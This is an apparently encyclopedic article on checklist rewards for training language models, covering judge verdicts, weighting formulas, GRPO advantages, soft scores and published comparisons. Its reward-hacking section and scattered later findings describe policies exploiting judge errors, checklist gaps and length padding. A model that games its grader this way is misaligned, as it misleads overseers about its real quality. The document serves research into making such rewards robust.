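# Checklist rewards: training language models on a judge model's yes-or-no answers

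## How a checklist becomes a training reward

A checklist reward scores a language model's response against a list of requirements. A second language model answers yes or no to whether the response meets each requirement, and a formula combines the answers into one number. Developers use that number as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones that scored well. They use this method for tasks such as giving medical advice, explaining science and following long instructions, where an ordinary computer program cannot tell a good response from a bad one.

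The model being trained is the *policy*. It assigns probabilities to the possible next words, so sampling from it repeatedly gives different responses to the same prompt. The responses sampled for one prompt in one training step form a *group*. A second model, the *judge*, receives the prompt, a response and the *checklist*, while the policy receives only the prompt. Each requirement on the checklist is an *item*, and its *weight* is the number of points it is worth. The judge's answer on one item for one response is a *verdict*, either 1 for yes or 0 for no. Many papers call the checklist a "rubric", the item a "criterion" and the judge a "verifier".

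Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, published about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own checklist. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the checklists with access to reference answers, and they average 7.5 items. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting too fast can cause complications. The checklist for this question has seven items. Applying the formula correctly earns 5 points, and so does recommending the 150. Explaining why the first correction is only partial earns 4. Three smaller items cover the arithmetic, the patient's data and the meaning of one of the blood values, and a last "pitfall" item has a weight of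 −1. A response that gives only the 780 figure can therefore earn the points for the formula but miss those for the dose.

The judge's instructions determine what counts as a yes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) print theirs in full in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their judge gets the whole checklist in one call and returns a short explanation followed by true or false for each item. If an item contains several requirements, the response has to meet all of them, but if it lists examples after words like "such as" or "including", one is enough. Gunjal and colleagues had the judge assess each item separately when they computed a weighted sum, which takes more calls as checklists grow.

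### Tasks that no program can check

Reinforcement learning is most reliable when a program does the scoring, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known result or by running tests on code. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe credits such rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned score and developers can therefore train against it for longer. But a fixed rule only works for tasks with an outcome that a program can check.

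Most requests have no such outcome. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, described settings where "there is no program that computes the system's objective". Some demands in an ordinary instruction can be checked, such as a word limit or a required keyword. But Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* that training on those alone teaches correct answers and formatting and ignores whether the response is on topic or in a suitable style.

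Before checklists, developers could get around this by training a *reward model* on human choices between pairs of responses, or by asking a judge for one overall grade. Human choices are expensive to collect in bulk, and they don't include the reasons behind them, so the reward model may learn to reward length or formatting instead. Overall grades from a judge have known biases too. Wolfe lists, among others, preferences for longer responses and for the judge's own writing.

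A checklist replaces the broad question with narrow ones, in the hope that a model will answer them more accurately. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that models in their work at OpenAI were better at deciding whether a text contains an apology than at rating it against a long policy document. Gunjal and colleagues and Viswanathan and colleagues both report that training with a checklist worked better than training with an overall grade alone.

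The two kinds of task overlap. Gunjal and colleagues note that a program-checked reward is a checklist with one item of weight 1, whose verdict comes from a program. A reward can also combine a program with a judge. For items like "does the response contain the letter R at least three times?", which language models often get wrong, Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write a small checking program and averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

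### The standard formula

Write *w* for the weight of an item and *v* for the verdict on it. For a checklist of *k* items, all with positive weights, the standard reward is

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The reward is the share of the available points that the response earns. It runs from 0 to 1, and dividing by the available points puts prompts with long and short checklists on the same scale. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give a more general version in which any item-level score, such as a probability, can replace the yes-or-no verdict.

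The weights usually come from a language model or a rule of thumb. Viswanathan and colleagues asked the model that wrote each checklist to rate each item's importance from 0 to 100. Gunjal and colleagues asked for a label for each item and set the weight of each label by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall.

Adding up points is simple and remains the common approach, according to Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They note, however, that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same total, so the reward does not show which items a response met.

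### From rewards to updates

The reward by itself does not say whether to make a response more or less likely. Is 0.6 good? That depends on what else the policy could have written. The method that most checklist work uses to settle this is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others in its group:

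advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every word of a response receives the same advantage. The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains. To keep the steps small, training limits how much a single update can gain from changing a word's probability and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

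A small example shows the whole path. A checklist has four items, A, B, C and D, with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1. Item D asks for clear headings. The policy produces four responses, and the judge returns these verdicts:

| Response | A (5) | B (3) | C (1) | D (1) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
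| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.34 |

The weights add up to 10, and Response 1 earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, so its reward is 7 / 10 = 0.7. The mean reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.112. Response 1 is 0.05 above the mean, or about 0.05 / 0.112 = 0.45 standard deviations.

Training makes Response 3 less likely even though it earns 60% of the points. If Response 2 were removed from the group, the mean would fall to 0.6 and Response 3's advantage would be zero. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that GRPO often draws many responses per prompt because each response's advantage depends on the rest of the group. Shao and colleagues drew 64, and Gunjal and colleagues drew 16.

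Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the gaps between rewards. Suppose the four rewards were 0.655, 0.665, 0.645 and 0.635. The gaps are a tenth as large as before, but the advantages are the same. A group of nearly equal responses can therefore push the policy about as hard as a group of very unequal ones, so it matters a good deal whether those small gaps reflect real differences between the responses. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the group doesn't push the policy at all.

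*RAR²* (2026), a paper from Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, writes the gap between a response's reward and the group mean as a sum over checklist items, which shows how much each item contributes. An item's contribution is its share of the total weight multiplied by the difference between the response's verdict on that item and the group's average verdict. For Response 1, item B contributes 0.3 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.075, and item C cancels this with +0.075. Item D contributes +0.05 for the response's headings, so Response 1's reward is 0.05 above the group mean. Item A has half the total weight but contributes nothing because all four responses meet it.

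### Items with negative weights

Some items describe faults, such as a false claim or needless length. A yes from the judge on these items should count against the response, so the formula above needs to be adjusted. There are two common ways to do this.

Mahmoud and colleagues give a response points for avoiding a fault. If the checklist item describing the fault has weight −2, a response without the fault earns 2 points and a response with it earns none. The 2 points also count toward the denominator, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. *RAR²* instead subtracts points when the fault is present, so the reward can fall below zero. It leaves negative weights out of the denominator, which therefore equals the best achievable score.

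A fault item of weight −2, added to the example, can be scored in two ways. If avoiding the fault earns credit, Response 1 scores 9/12 = 0.75 when it avoids the fault and 7/12, about 0.58, when it commits it. If committing the fault subtracts points, the scores are 7/10 = 0.7 and 5/10 = 0.5. An empty response, which meets none of the other items and commits no fault, scores 2/12, about 0.17, under the first rule and 0 under the second.

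The reported reward levels therefore differ, and comparing reward curves between papers can mislead. Both rules give identical advantages in standard GRPO, however. Within one prompt, the credited score is the subtracted score with a constant added and a different denominator. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. The advantages differ only if the developer cuts negative rewards off at zero, or uses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In that variant, a two-point fault lowers the reward by 2/10 under one rule and 2/12 under the other.

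A more practical danger is that an item's wording can make the reward favor the wrong answer. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights in training by phrasing pitfalls as things to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving them a positive weight. This works only if every pitfall is phrased that way, and the two sample checklists in their appendix are inconsistent. The pitfall in the bicarbonate checklist describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, while the pitfall in a chemistry checklist says that the answer "must not" make a certain assumption. Both show a weight of −1. Taken literally, that weight penalizes a chemistry answer for avoiding the assumption, while a positive weight would reward a medical answer for omitting the risks. Whoever builds the reward has to check whether a yes to each item indicates a good answer or a fault.

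### Where reward hacking can enter

*Reward hacking* means raising the training reward while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. The term does not imply intent by the policy, since training reinforces whatever scores above average, even if it isn't good. With a checklist reward, the score can diverge from quality in two places.

The judge may make mistakes. Suppose that in the example it wrongly answers yes on item B for Response 4, the weakest of the group. That response's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and its advantage rises from −1.34 to +0.90. This also raises the group mean, so the advantage of Response 1, whose verdicts are all correct, falls from +0.45 to −0.30. A single mistake like this is only noise, but it becomes reward hacking when some feature of the text repeatedly leads the judge to answer yes wrongly, because training then reinforces that feature.

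The checklist may also omit something. Suppose Response 2 contains a false statement that none of the four items asks about. The judge answers every item correctly, the advantage is still 1.34, and training makes the response more likely, including the false statement. A better judge wouldn't fix this if it still assessed only the listed items. Viswanathan and colleagues seem to have encountered this problem in their first experiments, when models sometimes produced a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added one item to every checklist, at the maximum weight of 100, requiring the response to address the request directly, avoid off-topic material, and suit the context.

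Mahmoud and colleagues isolate judge error by comparing the training judge with a panel of stronger models on the same responses and checklist. To find what the checklist misses, they ask strong judges to compare responses first using the checklist and then without it.

### Origins

Researchers were scoring responses rule by rule before the checklist reward. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind built the dialogue agent Sparrow around 23 plain-language rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". People judged conversations against one rule at a time, and a model learned from their labels to answer Yes or No on whether a conversation broke a given rule. The reward combined the average of this model's rule scores with a score for general preference. Later that year, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmfulness with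 a model's judgments. The model being trained first criticised and revised its own responses according to written principles, and learned from the revisions. A model then picked the less harmful of two responses according to one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and a preference model trained on those picks supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. At that stage, the principles affected training only through the preference model's single score, and with too much of this training the policy began to add stock phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI came closest to the present form of the checklist reward. They had a model estimate the probability that each of a set of short statements was true of a response, such as that it contains a short apology or is judgmental. They fitted a weight to each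 statement and added the weighted sum directly to the reward during training. Their statements covered only safety behaviour, and they used the same set for every request that called for the same type of answer.

In 2025 the lists used in training became specific to each prompt. HealthBench, an evaluation with 5,000 medical conversations, already graded each one on items that physicians wrote for it. In July 2025 Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions by sampling responses of varying quality and asking a model to list the ways they could fail. They used the scores to pick the better response in each pair, then trained on the pairs. In the same month, Gunjal and colleagues used the weighted sum directly as the reward in GRPO. This second approach has since become more common. Of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao tabulated in August 2026, eight train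 with GRPO and a ninth with an extension of it, while three use direct training on pairs or a variant of it.

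## Checklist rewards compared with a single overall score

A checklist reward differs from a single overall score in two ways. The judge gets a written list of what a good response needs, and it answers separately on each item. Developers can also keep the list but ask the judge for one score. Gunjal and colleagues call this *implicit aggregation*, and they call taking a weighted sum of the separate answers *explicit aggregation*. The distinction matters because some of the best-known gains from checklist rewards come from runs that used implicit aggregation.

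### Reasons to score items separately

One reason to use a checklist is that it can give partial credit. If a reward only separates right from wrong, most responses early in training get no reward and the policy has little to learn from. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory point out in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that a checklist can rank poor, partial and nearly complete answers.

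But a rating from 1 to 10 can do that too. A checklist with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1 has 16 possible patterns of verdicts but only 11 possible totals, one more than the ten ratings. The difference may lie in how judges use a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn in *Autorubric* that a model rating text directly can give response after response the same score, such as 3 out of 5, which would leave GRPO no differences in score to learn from.

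Noise is another reason. Suppose the judge makes a random error on each item, with variance τ², and the errors are independent. Bhattarai and colleagues show that the error in the weighted reward then has variance τ² / M, where

M = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

Bhattarai and colleagues call M the effective number of criteria. Four items of equal weight give M = 4. Weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 give M = 100 / 36, or about 2.8, because the two heavier items dominate. The variance of the error then falls to a little over a third of its original value, while an overall score with the same τ² gets no reduction. This reduction depends on the errors being independent. If a confident tone makes the judge answer yes on every item, averaging doesn't help, as they acknowledge.

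Narrow questions can also catch failures that a broad one misses. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Their judge, when asked for one overall score, gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages. With a two-item checklist, the same judge gave them 95.2 and 0. They chose this single example to make the point, so it shows how an overall score can fail but not how often.

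### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ran GRPO for 300 steps on their medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions, having asked for 7 to 20 items per checklist. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge throughout, and they varied what it saw and how it answered:

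- a plain rating from 1 to 10, from the question and response alone
- the same rating with a reference answer to compare against
- explicit aggregation with four generic items, such as conciseness and correctness, for every question
- explicit aggregation with the checklist written for the question
- implicit aggregation with that same checklist, as one rating from 1 to 10

Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Implicit aggregation beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%. Implicit aggregation beat the rating with a reference answer by only a small margin. Explicit aggregation, whose scores appear only in a chart, also beat the untrained model but was weaker overall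 than implicit aggregation. The generic items did worse, which the researchers attributed to their missing the requirements of particular questions.

A further experiment gives exact figures. Here they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw, besides the conversation and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
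| A checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

In every row the judge gave one overall rating, so the 12-point difference between the first row and the fourth comes from telling the judge what to look for, not from scoring items separately. A reference answer alone accounts for almost 8 of those points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest checklist version "significantly surpasses" the rating with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

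*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether separate scoring adds anything once the judge has the checklist. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the same set of medical checklists with each kind of aggregation, three runs each. A judge from a different developer than the training judge's then gave the trained models two HealthBench scores, one on the items specific to each conversation and one on a set of physicians' consensus items that training had not used.

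| Model | Items specific to the conversation | Physicians' consensus items |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Explicit aggregation | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Implicit aggregation | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Implicit aggregation did better on both measures, although both trained models scored far below the untrained one on the consensus items. The paper's explanation is that a sum rewards each item separately, so a response can make up for missing the main decision by covering easy points. A judge that considers the whole list together can give such a response a low score. The same ordering held for an 8-billion-parameter model and for ordinary dialogue. In science, though, switching to implicit aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, and the paper suggests that a judge has difficulty weighing a long list of technical derivations at once.

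This is evidence against the usual weighted sum, at least in medicine. Explicit aggregation still has one practical advantage, because a developer can see which items a response met and adjust their weights.

The choice of judge may matter as much as the checklist. When Gunjal and colleagues repeated their medical training with four judges, implicit aggregation beat the plain rating by 4.7 points with the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, by 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter judge and by 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a different 4-billion-parameter model by implicit aggregation with five judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 25.7% to between 29.6% and 33.9% depending on the judge, a range of 4.3 points with the same checklists. Asking the judge for one score did not prevent padding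 either. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters, while answers from the trained models they measured averaged between 3,016 and 4,742.

A checklist doesn't help equally on every task. *ARES* (2026), which generates checklists from documents, compares its checklist reward with what it calls a "blind judge", using the same data and GRPO setup. The average over seven benchmarks was 52.69 with the checklist and 49.53 with the blind judge. Nearly all of that gain came from IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions on matters such as length, format and keywords. There the checklist reward led to a score of 54.88, compared with 34.20 for the blind judge. Without IFEval, the averages are 52.3 with the checklist and 52.1 with the blind judge, and on HealthBench the blind judge did better, with 44.43 compared with 41.45. This pattern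 makes sense if a checklist mainly helps when a request contains several specific requirements that a judge giving an overall score can overlook.

### Checklists and trained reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues worked with requests of that kind. To build their checklists, they collected sample responses from four small models and had a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, list the possible failures. They compared this with a direct method, in which the large model was given only the instruction and turned it into a list of requirements. When they read 50 cases themselves, they preferred the sample-based checklist 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. Training on the sample-based checklists also produced better models. Training on the direct checklists slightly lowered the model's IFEval score.

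To make training data, they sampled two responses to each instruction from the policy. The 72-billion-parameter model then judged each response, scoring it from 0 to 100 on every item and averaging repeated scores. The response with the higher weighted average across items became the preferred one, and they kept only the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one item. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) then trained the policy to favor the preferred response over the other in each pair. Unlike GRPO, this method uses the weighted averages only to decide which response is preferred, so the size of the gap between them has no effect on the update once a pair is in the training set.

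The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they chose the preferred responses with two trained reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge giving one overall score. The table gives average accuracy on IFEval, the share of requirements met on InFoBench, the share of responses meeting every constraint on FollowBench, and win rates on two general tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

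| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

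The checklist was the only reward that improved the policy on all five tests. The most controlled comparison is with the overall score, since the judge and its instructions were nearly the same, and the checklist led by 3.4 to 8.0 points. The programs that helped score some checklist items explain only part of this lead, because the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without them. The experiment can't separate the value of the list from the value of scoring its items one by one, because it didn't include a version in which the judge read the checklist and gave a single score.

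The results against reward models are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Training with the checklist gave better scores than training with Skywork, a reward model, on the three tests that count how many requirements a response meets, which is also what the checklist measures. Skywork gave better scores on the two tests that compare the overall quality of responses, narrowly on Arena-Hard and by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. Adjusting AlpacaEval for response length cuts that lead to 4.4 points and leaves the checklist-trained model less than a point above the untrained model. Skywork also picked the better response more often on RewardBench, a test of reward models. On its safety questions, Skywork was right 93.0% of the time and the checklist 71.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such a test poorly predicts how useful a reward is in training, and they do not recommend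 checklists as a substitute for safety training.

In another experiment, training started from the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The checklist raised its FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but imitating responses from real conversations raised it to 55.8. Scoring the pairs with the judge took about four days on eight high-end GPUs, while each training run took about three hours.

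### Gains by the training judge and by independent tests

A higher score is weaker evidence of improvement when the same judge supplied the reward and graded the test, because the policy may have learned to produce what that judge tends to score highly. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini did both for the medical models. Physicians wrote the HealthBench items, so the test was partly independent, but the judge's biases could still have inflated the 31% gain. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is less exposed to this problem because those questions have an answer key.

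The gap between the two kinds of measurement can be large. Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on questions and checklists that a model had written from scientific documents. On held-out questions, the training judge's score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Tests with answer keys also improved, by much less:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
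| GPQA Main | 25.22 | 33.93 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.24 | 32.32 |
| MATH | 50.06 | 52.88 |
| GSM8K | 84.53 | 85.44 |

GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained model scored about as well as guessing. Part of the improvement might therefore come from answering in the expected form rather than from better reasoning. Bhattarai and colleagues ran the training once and did not compare it with a single-score reward. They say judge-specific reward hacking remains possible.

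Independent grading is also limited in the five tests that Viswanathan and colleagues used, because only IFEval is scored entirely by a program. The checklist's gain on IFEval was 1.3 points, and they note that small differences on that test are probably noise. Its 3.4-point lead over the same judge's overall score is better evidence.

A small training run by Rao and Callison-Burch produced a modest gain that is hard to confirm. They used 402 prompts with complex instructions, each with about seven checklist items from human experts, and held out a fifth for validation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Judging cost about $12 for the 50 training steps. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the last two.

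On the 81 validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints, and the number of responses meeting every item rose from 21 to 30. The paper acknowledges that choosing the best checkpoint on the same prompts used to measure the gain makes the gain look larger. GPT-5.4-mini then graded new responses from the original and trained models. The improvement shrank to 0.023, and a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time if training had no effect. This check is inconclusive, and because both the responses and the judge had changed, it can't show whether the first judge had been too generous. IFEval scores also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. The experiment did not compare the checklist reward with a single-score reward.

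### Larger models and developers' reports

Most of the published comparisons come from training small models. Gunjal and colleagues and Viswanathan and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, and the direct test of explicit against implicit aggregation used models with 4 and 8 billion. Developers have applied checklist rewards to larger models, but their reports mainly describe what worked as part of a whole training process.

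The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, gives one of the fuller accounts. StepFun's 32-billion-parameter model searches the web and writes research reports. Using a large general model to score every checklist item would have taken dozens of calls per report, so StepFun trained a dedicated judge to imitate a stronger model's scores. The system scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, where experts wrote the checklists. People comparing reports without knowing their source also rated its reports above those of larger models such as DeepSeek-V3.2. That comparison is more independent than most of the evidence from small models. However, the system had already been through two earlier stages of training, so its results can't be credited to the checklist reward.

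Other developers appear to use similar methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others as signs that checklist-guided rewards, model-based rewards and program checks matter in large-scale training. It groups the three together, so it is unclear how much each developer relies on checklists.

The most detailed results on a large model come from Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. They work at Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them at a time. Mehta and Chen trained a small set of added parameters separately on each of five datasets, three of which used checklists with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. Other graders confirmed several of the gains:

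| Training data | Test | Grader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions | AdvancedIF | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| Complex instructions | IFBench | Program | 72.3% | 76.8% |
| Office tasks with tools | AutomationBench | Program | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Questions about documents | GDP.pdf | GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.4% | 24.2% |

The largest gain in the table comes from the evaluation that the training judge graded, with the same prompt it had used in training. But the model trained on documents also gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, where a program does the grading and the tasks involve tools the model had not trained with. On the same benchmark, the share of tasks in which this model broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%.

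These results make it unlikely that checklist training only teaches a large model to score well with one judge model. They don't show that a checklist works better than an overall score at this scale, because Mehta and Chen compared each trained model only with the original, not with a model trained on the same tasks using a single overall score.

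## Yes-or-no verdicts, probabilities and partial credit

In the standard formula, the judge's verdict on each item is either 0 or 1, so a response that covers half of what an item requires earns all of the item's points or none. A *soft score* replaces the verdict with a number between 0 and 1, such as the judge's probability of answering yes. The rest of the formula stays the same.

Even with yes-or-no verdicts, a checklist gives partial credit to a response that passes only some items, so many more responses earn a reward. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applied several reward formulas to the same 6,000 responses from training. Only 0.35% earned any reward when each response passed or failed as a whole, compared with 62.2% when the reward was proportional to the checklist score. Soft scores add partial credit within an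 item, but the case for that is less clear.

### Ways to read the judge's answer

The simplest way to get a verdict is to let the judge write yes or no. The judge gives yes some probability *p*. If the developer samples the answer, a judge with *p* = 0.45 answers yes in 45% of calls. If the developer always takes the more probable answer, the same judge answers no every time. Both methods produce a 0 or a 1, but they affect training differently.

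A developer who can see the judge's probabilities can use them directly. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the gap between two log-probabilities:

Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

soft score = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.36 to "Yes", 0.44 to "No" and the remaining 0.20 to other words. Then Δ is about −0.20 and the soft score is 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.45. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different rule. If the judge answers yes, the score is the probability of yes, and if it answers no, the score is one minus the probability of no. The two rules agree when nearly all the probability falls on the two words. When it doesn't, the second rule can score a no higher than a yes. In this example, it gives 0.36 for a yes and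 0.56 for a no.

Some providers don't release their models' probabilities. A developer can then ask the same question several times and average the answers, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) does for each item. Five yeses out of eight give a score of 0.625.

The judge can also give a number directly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had a model rate responses between 0 and 1 on five safety rules, and used the average to decide which of two responses to prefer. Liu and colleagues have judges rate a response from 1 to 5 on the whole checklist. The score is the *expected rating*, the sum of each possible rating times its probability, so a judge split evenly between 4 and 5 gives 4.5.

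A *probe* predicts the verdict from the judge model's internal computations instead of its written answer. As a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each word, called a *hidden state*. Xie and colleagues gave the judge model a question, a response and one checklist item, and took the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They trained the probe, a small linear classifier, to predict from this hidden state whether GPT-4o would say the response met the item. The probe outputs a probability, and training it doesn't change the judge model.

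Finally, the judge can grade each item 1 if the response fully meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't meet it. This grade describes how much of the item the response covers. A probability of 0.5 is more ambiguous, because it can come from a half-complete response or from uncertainty about whether a complete one is right.

### Written reasoning and the judge's probability

Many judges write an explanation before they answer, and this makes the probability of the final word much less useful. By that point the explanation usually contains the conclusion. After "the response never mentions the risks, so it fails this item", the judge is almost certain to write "no", even if it might have reasoned its way to "yes" on another attempt. Most of the uncertainty is now in which explanation the judge happens to write:

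P(yes) = sum over explanations of P(explanation) × P(yes, given that explanation)

Suppose 45% of the judge's possible explanations conclude that a response meets the item, and the judge then gives the matching answer with probability 0.99. The overall probability of yes is about 0.45. But a developer who reads the probability of yes after one explanation will see either 0.99 or 0.01.

Sampling several explanations and averaging their verdicts would recover the 0.45, but it requires more calls to the judge. Another option is to ask the judge for its answer straight away, as Xie and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues do when they read probabilities. This may reduce accuracy on items that need careful checking. Su and colleagues call it an open question how much reasoning a judge needs, even to compare an answer with a reference.

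### Effects on the reward

A sampled verdict has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero as the judge becomes certain. The soft score equals *p* every time, so it keeps the mean and removes the sampling noise. Averaging *n* sampled answers reduces the variance to *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. Taking the more probable answer also removes the noise, but it turns both 0.51 and 0.99 into 1, which discards how far *p* was from 0.5.

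The four-response example from the first section shows how much this can matter. Its items A, B, C and D have weights 5, 3, 1 and 1. Suppose the judge is certain about A, C and D, but gives the four responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on item B.

| Response | Probability on B | Reward with the more probable answer | Advantage | Reward with the soft score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
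| 1 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.835 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | −0.45 | 0.615 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1.34 | 0.515 | −1.34 |

Response 1 earns 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 for partly meeting item B, enough to overtake Response 2. With sampled verdicts, the order would vary from one call to the next. Response 1 would score 1.0 in 45% of cases and 0.7 in the rest, while Response 2 would score 0.8 in 90% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, so Response 1 would come out ahead about half the time. With the same judge and the same probabilities, training may therefore favor Response 2, Response 1 or whichever scores higher on a given call, depending on how the score is computed.

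Sampling noise mostly averages out over many training steps. If GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, sampled verdicts and soft scores give exactly the same advantages on average. In standard GRPO the match is only approximate, because the standard deviation also depends on the sampled verdicts. The benefit of soft scores here is that the policy can learn the same amount from fewer responses. Taking the more probable answer instead changes the average reward, and more data doesn't correct that.

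Soft scores also break ties. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose responses all receive the same score. For a single yes-or-no item that each response meets with probability *q*, a group of size *G* ties with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. With eight responses and *q* = 0.9, that is 43%. Ties are less likely with longer checklists but still occur. For one of the trained models in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses received full checklist credit in 41.2% of groups.

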